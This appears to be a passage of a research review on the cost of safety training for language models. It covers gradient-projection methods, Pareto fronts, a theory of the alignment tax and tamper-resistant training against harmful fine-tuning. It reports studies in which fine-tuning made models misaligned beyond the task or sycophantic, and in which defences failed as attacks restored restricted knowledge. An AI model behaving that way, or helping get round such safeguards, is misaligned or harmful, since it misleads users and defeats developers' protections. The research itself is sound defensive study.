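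Niu and colleagues prove that a sufficiently small projected step doesn't make the safety objective worse. The step may not improve it either, because the projection would remove the entire safety gradient if that gradient acted only on inputs that ordinary text also uses. Experiments are needed to determine whether enough of the gradient remains to make progress.

They answered it with reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to each prompt, a second model rates their safety, and training makes the higher-rated replies more likely. The first two rows of the table show attack success rates (lower is better), and the other rows show ability (higher is better).

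| Test | Llama 3 8B, before | Llama 3 8B, after | Qwen 2.5 7B, before | Qwen 2.5 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (ASR) | 7.50 | 0.18 | 13.83 | 0.50 |
| SORRY-Bench (ASR) | 34.15 | 16.81 | 41.88 | 19.54 |
| AlpacaEval (instructions) | 96.15 | 93.23 | 94.35 | 94.33 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 63.79 | 63.64 | 71.71 | 71.74 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | 23.18 | 22.47 | 27.72 | 27.68 |
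| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.44 | 76.42 | 81.65 | 81.96 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 27.55 | 27.10 | 74.80 | 75.05 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 5.70 | 5.00 | 37.80 | 39.00 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 13.37 | 13.43 | 24.07 | 24.05 |

Qwen became much safer with no clear loss on any of these tests. Llama lost 2.9 points on AlpacaEval and smaller amounts on SuperGPQA, OlympiadBench, MATH and MMLU. The AlpacaEval loss is notable because the general instructions in the reference data come from the same research project as that test. The mathematics examples come from GSM8K, so neither the AlpacaEval nor the GSM8K result shows how well the protection extends to unfamiliar tasks.

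A competing method, BFPO, trains on a mixture of helpfulness and safety data. Llama scored higher on AlpacaEval (97.20) and GSM8K (78.32) with BFPO than with NSPO, but its attack success rates were also higher, at 4.16 on HarmBench and 29.73 on SORRY-Bench.

Increasing the number of reference examples from 500 to 2,000 improved general ability but made the models less safe. More examples use more input directions, which leaves fewer for safety training to change. Raising the eigenvalue threshold had the opposite effect, making the models safer but less able. Safety and ability were therefore only partly separable, and the developer still had to choose how much of each to protect. But allowing fewer directions also restricts training in general, so these results don't show that safety and ability conflicted specifically in the excluded directions.

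### Controls for a shorter update

Projection shortens a gradient as well as changing its direction. If it removes a fraction $f$ of the squared length, the remaining gradient is $\sqrt{1-f}$ times as long as the original, or half as long when $f = 0.75$. A shorter step would preserve more of the original model even if its direction had nothing to do with conflict. Kim, Kwak and colleagues' experiments make this a serious possibility, because gentler training settings alone prevented most of the damage from harmless fine-tuning.

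The simplest control is to use the original gradient with a smaller learning rate. Scaling the gradient instead may not work, because Adam's rescaling would largely cancel the change. The researcher should measure how far the weights moved when the conflicting part was removed, and match that distance in the control.

A fair comparison also requires the projected run and the control to reach the same level of safety, because steps of equal length can make different amounts of progress. When $f = 0.75$, a projected step makes 25% of the original first-order progress on the training goal, while an unprojected step of the same length makes 50%. At equal distance, the control could therefore lose more ability simply because it became safer.

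Removing random directions from the gradient, instead of the chosen ones, tests whether the choice of directions matters. For OGPSA, this control would amount to ordinary training, because removing two random directions from the gradient of a model with 7 billion weights would typically reduce its squared length by less than a billionth. A better control would remove as much of the gradient's length as OGPSA does, but along gradients from unrelated text. For NSPO, which may exclude a large share of each matrix's input directions, a random set of equal size would be informative.

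A KL penalty is an alternative way to preserve ability, because it discourages changes in the model's outputs without specifying any directions in weight space. The table lists the controls each paper ran.

| Method | Same training without projection | Shorter update | Random projection | KL penalty in place of projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGrad | No | No | No | No |
| NeuronGuard | Yes | No | No | No |
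| OGPSA | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| NSPO | Yes | No | No | Yes, at one strength |

As a partial control for OGPSA, Sun and colleagues averaged the weights of the original and safety-trained models, which halves the update. In Qwen, the averaged model scored 60.4% on IFEval, 50.0% on WildChat and 73.4% on StrongReject. OGPSA did better on all three, so halving the update doesn't explain its result. In Llama, averaging gave a better IFEval score than OGPSA, 62.1% against 57.7%, but worse safety, with 36.0% on WildChat and 83.3% on StrongReject. They tested only one mixing ratio, and a different one might have come closer to OGPSA's balance. The run with outdated gradient directions also suggests that direction matters, although removing those directions may have taken out less of the gradient as training went on.

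Niu and colleagues compared NSPO's projection with reinforcement learning that used a KL penalty instead, and with reinforcement learning that used neither. Training with neither made the models safe but much less capable. Adding the penalty preserved capability but lost much of the safety, while NSPO kept most of both. The penalty's strength is unclear because the paper gives its coefficient as 0.1 in one place and 0.001 in another. A single setting also can't show what a well-tuned penalty would achieve.

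They also plotted the changes in Qwen's weights, and NSPO appeared to move the model further than either alternative. If so, a shorter update can't explain why NSPO preserved ability. But they made the plots with t-SNE, which compresses many dimensions into two and doesn't preserve distances reliably. The length of the total weight change would show whether NSPO moved the model further, and it is easy to compute by subtracting the old weights from the new ones.

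## What Pareto fronts show about the cost of safety

Most experiments on gradient surgery, including those on OGPSA and NSPO, compare only a few trained models, so a different setting might have given a better balance between safety and ability. A Pareto front shows how much ability a model loses for each further gain in safety with the best methods tried so far. Several groups have measured such fronts, and one theory is meant to predict their shape.

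### How to trace and read a front

To trace a front, a researcher trains the same model many times while varying a setting that shifts the balance between safety and ability, such as the weight on the safety loss or the strength of a KL penalty. The researcher plots each run as a point by its safety and ability scores, then removes every point for which another is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The remaining points are the measured front.

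Suppose the models from five runs refuse 60%, 80%, 85%, 95% and 97% of harmful requests, and solve 80%, 74%, 78%, 70% and 50% of mathematics problems. The second is not on the Pareto front because the third is better on both measures. Along the front, raising refusals from 60% to 85% lowers accuracy by 2 points, while raising them from 95% to 97% lowers it by 20.

The choice of measures also affects which runs stay on the front. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) varied the share of safety examples in the fine-tuning data of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. At very high shares, usefulness fell noticeably with no meaningful gain in safety straight after training, so those runs look like a poor choice. But larger shares helped the models stay safe through later fine-tuning, so a developer who cares about that might still choose them.

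A fair front needs many training runs, because ordinary settings such as the learning rate affect both measures. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) describes a search over 108 combinations of learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data to balance unsafe answers against mistaken refusals. To compare whole fronts, researchers often use the hypervolume, which for two goals is the area between the front and a fixed point that scores poorly on both. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) uses this score for fronts traced by changing the weights on the goals in steps of 0.2. This method can miss points where the front curves inward.

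A measured Pareto front covers only the methods that someone has tried, so new results can move it outwards but never inwards. If the best model at a given level of safety scores 5 points below the original model in usefulness, then reaching that level requires losing at most 5 points. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation problems, likewise concludes from the evidence on alignment taxes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together rather than assume that some loss is unavoidable.

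Noise can make this upper bound wrong. Suppose 20 models all have a true accuracy of 70%, and a researcher tests each on 200 questions. The measured accuracies will have a standard deviation of about 3 points, and the best will typically be about 6 points too high. A front made of the best-looking runs is therefore too optimistic unless the researcher retests those runs on new questions or repeats the training with several random seeds. According to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers usually run such experiments once, with one fixed setting, because computing costs are high.

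### Young's theory of the alignment tax

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, derives the shape of the front from a single angle. The theory is about activations, the numbers that a model computes at each layer as it reads text, and not about weights. It has four parts:

- The **safety direction** $v$ is an arrow of length 1 in the space of activations. Moving the activations along it makes the model safer.
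- Each **capability direction** $c$ is an arrow of length 1 along which the score for one ability rises fastest. Together, these arrows span the **capability subspace** $C$.
- Safety training shifts the activations by $\delta$. The safety gain is $\Delta_S = \langle v, \delta\rangle$, and the change in an ability is $\Delta_C = \langle c, \delta\rangle$.
- The shift can be no longer than a **budget** $B$, which stands for a KL penalty that keeps the model close to its original outputs.

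These arrows point towards improvement, opposite to the loss gradients. Flipping both signs doesn't change the cosine, so a negative cosine between $v$ and $c$ still means conflict.

Let $\alpha$ be the angle between safety and a single capability. Any shift has a part along $c$, which changes the capability by $\Delta_C$, and a part at right angles to $c$, which has a length of at most $\sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2}$. The first part changes safety by $\Delta_C\cos\alpha$. The second adds the most safety when the developer uses all of the remaining length and points it as close to $v$ as possible. The largest safety gain for a given change in capability is therefore

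$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C \cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\,\sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2}$$

On a plot of safety against capability, this curve is part of an ellipse. Young defines the tax rate as the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the capability subspace:

$$\tau = \|P_C\, v\|^2$$

With one capability, $\tau = \cos^2\alpha$. If the developer keeps every capability exactly where it was, the largest safety gain is $B\sqrt{1-\tau}$.

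At a cosine of −0.3, $\tau$ is 0.09, and 95% of the maximum safety gain is available without lowering capability. Getting the last 5% would lower capability by $0.3B$. At a cosine of −0.9, $\tau$ is 0.81, and only 44% of the maximum gain is available without lowering capability. Gradient surgery at a cosine of −0.3 would lose 9% of the first-order safety progress instead of 5%, because surgery leaves the corrected step shorter, while Young's developer lengthens it again to use the whole budget.

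Each capability has its own tax rate, the squared cosine of the angle between its direction and the safety direction. The rates add up to $\tau$ only if the capability directions are at right angles. If they overlap, protecting one capability partly protects another, and the joint tax can be smaller than the sum of the individual rates.

### Does the tax shrink in larger models?

Young also splits the tax rate into two parts. The first comes from abilities that inherently overlap with safety, and a larger model would have the same overlap. For example, Young suggests that persuasive writing and manipulation may depend on the same skills, such as modelling a reader's beliefs. The second arises only because a model has to fit more features than it has dimensions, so unrelated features end up at slightly less than right angles.

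If the unrelated directions are random, each has an average squared cosine of $1/d$ with the safety direction, where $d$ is the number of activations in a layer. For $m'$ unrelated abilities,

$$\tau \approx \tau_0 + \frac{m'}{d}$$

where $\tau_0$ is the irreducible part. Take one ability with a built-in cosine of −0.3 and 100 unrelated ones. In a model with 4,096 activations per layer, $\tau$ is about 0.09 + 0.024, or 0.114. Doubling the width halves the second term and brings $\tau$ down to about 0.102. If the number of abilities grows as fast as the width, the second term doesn't shrink at all.

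One way to test the idea is to plot each ability's tax rate against width in a family of similar models. A rate that keeps falling would point to crowding, and one that levels off to a built-in overlap. Young accepts that real models don't arrange their features at random, so the exact rate of decline may be wrong even if both kinds of overlap exist.

### Problems with the theory

Squaring the cosine discards its sign. The tax rate is therefore the same whether safety training would harm an ability or improve it.

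| Cosine between safety and capability | $\tau$ | Safety gain if capability stays fixed | Change in capability at the maximum safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.81 | 44% of maximum | $-0.9B$ |
| −0.3 | 0.09 | 95% | $-0.3B$ |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 95% | $+0.3B$ |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 44% | $+0.9B$ |

At a cosine of 0.9, the developer has no reason to keep capability fixed. The step that makes the model safest also makes it more capable, so the tax is zero or negative. When the two directions coincide, Young's equation gives $\Delta_S = \Delta_C$, so safety and capability rise together. Young nevertheless describes this as the hard case, in which safety gains reduce capability almost one for one. The hard case is actually a cosine near −1. Elsewhere, Young notes that an improvement in capability can "subsidize" safety, but the tax rate doesn't reflect this.

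So $\tau$ measures how strongly safety and capability are coupled, but a developer also needs the sign of each cosine to know whether they conflict. *Value Alignment Tax* (Chen and Shen, 2026) explicitly makes a similar choice. Its tax measures how far a model's other values move together when training changes one of them, whether the movement is good or bad.

The sign of the cosine matters even more with several abilities. Suppose safety has a cosine of 0.6 with one ability and −0.6 with another, and the two abilities are at right angles. Then $\tau$ is 0.72, and keeping both abilities fixed leaves only 53% of the maximum safety gain. A developer who only prevents the second ability from falling can get 80% of the maximum, and the first ability improves as well.

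Another difficulty is that the theory describes activations, while training changes weights. For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the product of a vector on the output side and the matrix's input. The cosine between two such gradients is the output-side cosine times the input cosine. If safety and mathematics have an output-side cosine of −0.9, but harmful requests and mathematics problems produce inputs with a cosine of only 0.1, the gradients have a cosine of −0.09. Training could then shift the activations on harmful requests while barely changing those on mathematics problems. Young uses one average shift for all inputs, which leaves out this way of avoiding the tax.

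The theory is also linear, so it describes only small changes near the original model. It assumes that steps of equal size increase KL divergence equally in every direction, although Young shows that the equations still hold without this assumption if one rescales the axes first. This rescaling changes the angles between directions, much as Adam's rescaling does.

Young points out that several published results fit the theory, including NSPO's small losses of ability, but doesn't count them as evidence, because any theory with an adjustable degree of overlap would fit them too. Nobody has yet reported a real test, in which researchers would measure the signed cosines first, predict which abilities will decline and by how much, and only then train the model.

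### An early front: averaging two models

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared many methods on one plot. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model towards answers that people prefer. In the main experiments, OpenLLaMA 3B wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best, and the researchers trained OpenLLaMA on it. The reward reflected both helpfulness and harmlessness, so the plot's Pareto front reflects alignment broadly, not just refusals.

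As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation got steadily worse. Common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined. Lin and colleagues tried stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, training with LoRA, and keeping the outputs close to those of the original model. Each of these preserved more ability but gave up some reward. Almost everywhere, the best front came from model averaging, which simply mixes the weights from before and after RLHF:

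$$\theta_{\text{mix}} = (1-a)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + a\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

Varying $a$ from 0 to 1 traces a Pareto front without further training. Averaging beat mixing old pretraining text into the training data on two of three benchmarks, although there was up to four times as much of that text as RLHF data. That text was still only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, which may be why it protected so little.

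Averaging only the first eight of the 26 layers improved both the reward and the scores on language tasks. The fully trained model was therefore not on the front, and part of its apparent loss on language tasks was not needed to reach its reward. Lin and colleagues then divided the layers into three groups and chose a separate mixing ratio for each, which moved the front outwards again. For Zephyr 7B, a model built on Mistral 7B, this version with an average ratio of 0.2 raised the win rate against GPT-4's answers from 8.1% to 9.3% and the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9.

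In Young's theory, averaging traces a straight line inside the curved front, so the safety gain would be proportional to the share of the update that remains. The Zephyr result doesn't fit this prediction, because by the paper's formula the mixed model kept only about a fifth of the update on average and still beat the model that kept all of it. Lin and colleagues don't determine how low the alignment tax could go in theory.

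### Seven methods and a persistent trade-off

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Generalization*, traced fronts for a different problem. They wanted a model to learn a task from data that also teaches bad habits, without picking up those habits elsewhere. To prevent this, they allowed themselves only a small set of examples of good behaviour, less than a quarter the size of the task data. They compared seven ways of using it:

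1. mixing the examples into the training data, with or without extra weight;
2. a KL penalty that keeps the model's outputs on those examples close to the original model's;
3. a penalty on changes to its activations on those examples;
4. gradient projection, which makes each task gradient orthogonal to the gradient on those examples;
5. DPO on pairs of good and bad answers;
6. SafeLoRA, which projects the finished LoRA update onto a subspace taken from the difference between the aligned and base models;
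7. O-LoRA, which trains the task and the good behaviour in separate low-rank subspaces.

The first setting used Qwen3 8B, fine-tuned on harmful medical advice. The task was to give bad advice on medical questions, and the goal was to keep the model well behaved on everything else. The task is artificial, but it clearly tests whether a model can learn a behaviour in one domain without carrying it into others.

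The fronts showed a consistent trade-off between learning the task and behaving well on general questions. Mixing in about 300 examples of good behaviour slightly worsened behaviour on general questions. Giving those examples more weight improved behaviour, but the model learned the task less well. The KL penalty and DPO gave the best fronts, and longer training with the KL penalty improved the trade-off further. Results varied little between runs.

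In the second setting, a Gemma model with 2 billion weights learned to find greatest common divisors. Users in the training data sometimes proposed an answer, which was always correct, so the model learned to agree with them. After training, it was better at mathematics but more likely to confirm wrong answers that it could have corrected. In the examples of good behaviour, the assistant corrected users who had named the wrong capital city.

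Gradient projection had the best position on the plot here, although the KL penalty and the penalty on activations also looked promising. Projection had no obvious strength setting to vary, so it gave a single point instead of a curve. With six seeds, the 95% confidence intervals were wide for every method, and Azarbal and colleagues advise caution. The result is mild evidence that removing gradient conflict can help, but doesn't establish that projection beats a well-chosen KL penalty. Azarbal and colleagues also projected the gradients before passing them to the optimiser, so the optimiser could have brought some of the conflict back.

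A later study suggests that much of the trade-off in the medical setting is avoidable. In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on bad medical advice and measured how often the model gave misaligned answers.

| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers to medical questions |
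|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| Random ordinary examples mixed in | 4.4% | 52.0% |
| Selected ordinary examples mixed in | 1.5% | 52.4% |

Lower is better in the first column and higher is better in the second, because the task was to give bad medical advice. The researchers selected answers that were much less likely under deliberately misaligned models than under the aligned one, then dropped refusals. The added examples made up only 5% of the training data, or about 270, close to the number Azarbal and colleagues used, so the kind of example mattered a great deal.

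The two teams also reached different conclusions about the KL penalty, probably because they applied it to different text. Azarbal and colleagues penalised changes on the examples of good behaviour, whereas Kaczér and colleagues penalised changes on the medical data, which directly opposes learning the task. When Kaczér and colleagues varied the strength of their penalty, they found a clear trade-off between the two measures, while the selected examples did well on both. Each score in the table comes from a single run.

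### A comparison with repeated runs

In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) trained three open models on 5,000 safe answers, then fine-tuned each on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful. They repeated every fine-tuning run with three seeds. Their method limits how many safety examples may become noticeably worse, rather than the average damage. For the other methods, they used the original papers' settings where possible, so better tuning might move some of those methods' points.

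The table gives harmful scores on 700 prompts and accuracy on GSM8K, both in percent. Each ± is a standard deviation over the three seeds.

| Method | Qwen 3.5 4B, harmful score | Qwen 3.5 4B, accuracy | Qwen 3.5 9B, harmful score | Qwen 3.5 9B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 43.0 | 28.0 | 43.4 | 38.0 |
| After safety training | 35.0 | 17.0 | 54.6 | 25.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 63.7 ± 4.7 | 63.3 ± 6.4 | 68.1 ± 2.0 | 30.0 ± 8.0 |
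| Booster | 71.5 ± 1.2 | 42.7 ± 8.3 | 61.9 ± 2.3 | 59.7 ± 4.9 |
| Lisa | 53.2 ± 3.2 | 29.0 ± 4.1 | 62.2 ± 4.7 | 51.7 ± 4.9 |
| SafeLoRA | 35.8 ± 1.2 | 13.5 ± 0.5 | 50.1 ± 1.3 | 25.8 ± 2.9 |
| SafeGrad | 49.5 ± 2.6 | 54.2 ± 8.3 | 61.3 ± 2.8 | 31.7 ± 5.8 |
| AsFT | 34.8 ± 0.6 | 13.8 ± 1.6 | 52.9 ± 0.5 | 23.5 ± 3.6 |
| Entesari and Fazlyab's method | 36.0 ± 5.2 | 26.7 ± 11.0 | 54.8 ± 2.7 | 32.5 ± 8.7 |

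The 4B model shows a trade-off, since no method came close to the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning while keeping the harmful score near 35. SafeGrad, which uses gradient surgery, is in the middle of the measured Pareto front. It clearly reduced harm compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but three seeds are too few to tell whether it lost accuracy. They are also too few to establish that the model learned any mathematics with Entesari and Fazlyab's method, since its accuracy of 26.7% is less than one standard deviation above the 17% it started from.

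In the 9B model, ordinary fine-tuning wasn't on the front, because Booster had a lower harmful score and almost twice the accuracy. But in the 4B model, Booster did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on both measures. A front measured on one model may therefore be a poor guide to another, even within the same family.

Safety training also left the models less safe and less able than the released versions before the later fine-tuning began. It raised the harmful score of the 9B model from 43.4 to 54.6 and lowered its accuracy from 38% to 25%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the harmful score rose from 55.3 to 78.6. The resulting plots therefore reflect this procedure more than any basic conflict between safety and mathematics.

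On an easier task, classifying film reviews, there was hardly any trade-off. Entesari and Fazlyab's method cut the 4B model's harmful score from 54.6 to 34.0, and accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 95.7%.

### When a trade-off implies gradient conflict

Every point on a true Pareto front is Pareto-stationary, so with two losses, the gradients there point in exactly opposite directions unless one of them is zero. Because this is true of any Pareto front, gradient conflict there doesn't measure how much usefulness is lost by making a model safer.

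The cosine between the task and safety gradients at one point doesn't show how much task performance a model must eventually give up for safety. Suppose a model has a single weight $x$, a task loss of $x^2$ and a safety loss of $(x - 0.01)^2$. Everywhere between 0 and 0.01, the gradients point in opposite directions, so their cosine is −1, yet halfway between them each loss is only 0.000025. If the safety loss is instead $(x-10)^2$ and training starts at $x = -100$, the gradients point in the same direction at first, so their cosine is 1, but no value of $x$ brings both losses below 25.

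A measured trade-off is weak evidence that safety and usefulness are incompatible goals, because researchers usually plot test scores, which can move in opposite directions for other reasons.

Azarbal and colleagues taught the small Gemma model a rule for colouring points on a plane, in which the colour also depended on a trigger word. They then trained it to swap the colours when the trigger word was about positive emotions. The colours for other words were meant to stay the same, but accuracy on every other category of words fell from 100% to zero. Adding one word from another category to the training data fixed the answers for that word but did little for the rest, while adding five words from a category often helped other categories too. The old and new rules never contradict each other, because each word has only one right answer. The model lost the old rule because the training data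 didn't show which words the new one should apply to.

Lin and colleagues treat the alignment tax mainly as forgetting, in which a model loses skills that its new training data doesn't cover. Some gradient conflict must arise during this training, as it does when fine-tuning erodes refusals. But the conflict depends on the path training takes, and another path to the same level of safety might avoid it.

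In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained s1.1-7B, a model that reasons at length before answering, on safety examples written by other models or people. They then repeated the training with the same examples after s1.1-7B had reworded them.

| Safety data | Average reasoning score | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|
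| None | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| DirectRefusal, original wording | 18.5 | 99.5 |
| DirectRefusal, reworded | 48.7 | 96.3 |
| R1-ACT, original wording | 21.1 | 98.4 |
| R1-ACT, reworded | 42.3 | 98.4 |

With DirectRefusal, rewording recovered about three-quarters of the lost reasoning, though with slightly less safety. With R1-ACT, it recovered more than half at the same safety score. The original examples may well have produced strongly conflicting gradients, but most of that conflict would have come from unfamiliar wording rather than safety itself. This also counts against Young's explanation that reasoning suffers most in safety training because reasoning and safety share mechanisms inside the model, since those mechanisms were the same with the original and reworded examples.

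Kaczér and colleagues trained a model on algebra problems in which the symbols for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three altered versions, while training with their KL penalty, which penalises all change in the model's behaviour, reached at most 1%. Swapping the symbols is harmless, but the penalty kept the model from learning anything so unlike its earlier behaviour. In a more realistic test, on questions in Faroese, the penalty raised the score from 41.6% to 44.6%.

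Poor tuning can make a safety method seem to reduce accuracy more than it has to. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary LoRA with SafeLoRA over several settings and training lengths in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. In Llama 3.1 8B, the safest SafeLoRA run on GSM8K cut the share of harmful replies from 6.9% to 2.5%, but also cut accuracy from 68.5% to 49.7%. Another SafeLoRA run had 3.2% harmful replies and 67.8% accuracy. Someone who tried only the first run would conclude that safety meant losing about 19 points of accuracy, but the second was nearly as safe and lost less than one. In Qwen3 4B and 8B, the most accurate SafeLoRA runs on GSM8K were both safer and more accurate than LoRA.

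Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that the judge's errors could create an apparent trade-off. After they fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on multiple-choice science questions, it often answered harmful requests with a single letter. The judge rated many of these meaningless replies unsafe, and the measured share of harmful replies rose from 27% to 49%. The choice of test prompts also affected the results. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than the released model on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another.

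A researcher can find out how much of a measured tax comes from gradient conflict by summing the inner products of the reasoning gradient and each weight update, just as for a loss of refusals. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu et al., 2026) defines a tax for each step by comparing a combined step on safety and reasoning with a step on reasoning alone. To first order, that tax is the inner product of the reasoning gradient and the safety part of the step. Repeating the summation with reworded or more varied safety data would show how much of the conflict was avoidable.

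## What tamper-resistant training costs

Most of the methods compared so far work only for whoever runs the training, but tamper-resistant training has to protect a model after its weights are public.

Tamper-resistant training may make a model less capable at release and make harmless fine-tuning slower or less effective. It also takes computing power.

Most papers report capability at release, which takes only a few standard tests. Benign trainability takes more work to measure because a researcher has to fine-tune the protected model and an unprotected copy on the same harmless task, choose a good learning rate for each, and compare the final scores and the number of steps needed to reach them.

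A model can score well at release and still be very hard to fine-tune, because resistance to future changes doesn't affect its current answers. How much harder it becomes to fine-tune may depend on the angle between harmful and useful gradients (comparison C).

### TAR: training against simulated attacks

The best-known early method is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied to Llama 3 8B. Their main goal was to remove dangerous knowledge and stop others from putting it back. The method works as follows:

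1. Give the model an ordinary safeguard. Here, the researchers trained it so that its internal activity on restricted text resembled random noise.
2. Copy the weights and fine-tune the copy on restricted text for 64 steps, as an attacker would. This is the inner loop.
3. At several points during the simulated attack, compute a tamper-resistance loss, which is low if the attack is failing.
4. Compute a retain loss on ordinary text with the original weights. It penalises poor predictions and changes in the model's internal activity.
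5. Update the original weights to lower both losses, discard the copy and start again. This outer loop ran 750 times.

If $\theta'$ stands for the weights of the attacked copy, each outer step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\nabla L_{\text{TR}}(\theta') + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\nabla L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)\right)$$

An exact gradient would have to account for how a change in $\theta$ alters every step of the simulated attack. TAR instead uses a common shortcut: it computes the gradient at $\theta'$ and applies it to $\theta$ unchanged. TAR otherwise minimizes a weighted sum of two losses, and the ratio of $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ to $\lambda_{\text{retain}}$ sets the balance between resistance and capability.

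Tamper resistance depends heavily on the choice of loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues maximised the attacker's loss, the model learned to make that loss explode for the first few steps, but the attack then recovered. Maximising entropy, which keeps the model's predictions about restricted text spread evenly over all possible tokens, worked better, and the simulated attack eventually failed at every step.

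The measure of restricted knowledge is the score on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge in three fields. The measure of general knowledge is the score on MMLU without the subjects related to the restricted field. Guessing scores 25% on both tests. The last column is an average over up to 26 fine-tuning attacks.

| Field | General knowledge, undefended | General knowledge, TAR | Restricted knowledge, undefended | Restricted, TAR at release | Restricted, TAR after attacks |
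|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 67.3% | 54.7% | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 68.2% | 56.5% | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2% | 60.7% | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

The protection was much stronger than that of earlier methods, under which the biosecurity score rose back above 60%. But the training lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points. The full loss may be larger, because the general score leaves out related subjects, such as ordinary biology for the biosecurity model, where damage seems most likely.

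### How much of TAR's cost bought resistance?

Tamirisa and colleagues also trained partial versions of the biosecurity model.

| Version | General knowledge | Restricted, at release | Restricted, after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Initial safeguard only | 59.7% | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| Simulated attacks only | 62.5% | 47.3% | 35.5% |
| Both, $\lambda_{\text{TR}} = 1$ | 62.5% | 29.3% | 39.9% |
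| Both, $\lambda_{\text{TR}} = 4$ | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

With the weight $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ set to 1, the model lost 4.8 points of general knowledge, and attackers recovered 39.9% accuracy instead of 70.5%. Raising the weight to 4 removed another 7.8 points of general knowledge but lowered the attackers' accuracy by only 4.7 points. (The 4.7 comes from the paper's table, while its text gives nearly 10.) A weight of 1 therefore provided most of the resistance with less than half of the total loss in general knowledge.

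Training on simulated attacks without the initial safeguard gave almost the same resistance as the full method (35.5% against 35.2%) and kept 7.8 more points of general knowledge. But this version still answered 47.3% of restricted questions at release, so it isn't adequate on its own. Hiding restricted knowledge at release doesn't have to reduce general knowledge much. RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activity on restricted text, brought the biosecurity score down to 31.2% while reducing general knowledge by only 1.5 points, although fine-tuning easily reversed the unlearning.

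TAR had a worse trade-off when used to protect refusals. It lowered the average attack success rate after harmful fine-tuning from 72.5% to 63.9%, but the model's MT-Bench conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

To check whether the protected biosecurity model could still learn harmless material, the researchers fine-tuned it on economics texts. Its score on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its score on restricted questions rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. The model could evidently still learn, but they do not report results for an undefended model given the same training, so it is unclear whether it learned as much as it would have without the defense. Part of the gain may also come from recovering knowledge that TAR had damaged.

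Failed attacks on TAR models also tended to damage the models' general knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that anyone fine-tuning such a model has to keep restricted material out of the data or risk poor performance. Excluding that material might be difficult for some harmless users, such as vaccine laboratories.

The training also took a lot of compute. The simulated attacks alone required 48,000 fine-tuning steps, for 750 updates to the model itself. Longer simulated attacks gave longer-lasting protection, so making the model more resistant would take even more compute.

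Later evaluations were less favourable. *TamperBench* tested a TAR model that the original team had published, which scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Eight points of this 27-point drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers. TAR reduced the highest harmfulness score that any attack achieved by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

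The strength of the protection also depended on details of the attack. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed an outside finding that resistance at 1,000 steps varied with the order of the attacker's training examples, although it was consistent up to 500 steps. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* that a TAR model resisted the gentlest fine-tuning but relearned restricted biology within about 130 steps in every other setting they tested. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) decided against using TAR as a baseline in *Deep Ignorance* because they considered it compute-intensive and delicate.

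### Capability lost for little protection

*TamperBench* found no tendency for the defences that reduced capability the most to give the most protection. We might expect that tendency if harmful and useful learning were hard to separate. The study applied seven defences to three models with 8 billion weights, using the settings from each defence's original paper. It then searched for the attack settings that made each model most harmful without lowering its MMLU-Pro score by more than a tenth.

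Two of the defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, which is no better than guessing, since most questions have ten options. After malicious fine-tuning, these models still had an average harmfulness of at least 0.70. Four other defences, including Booster, left harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended model's on Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

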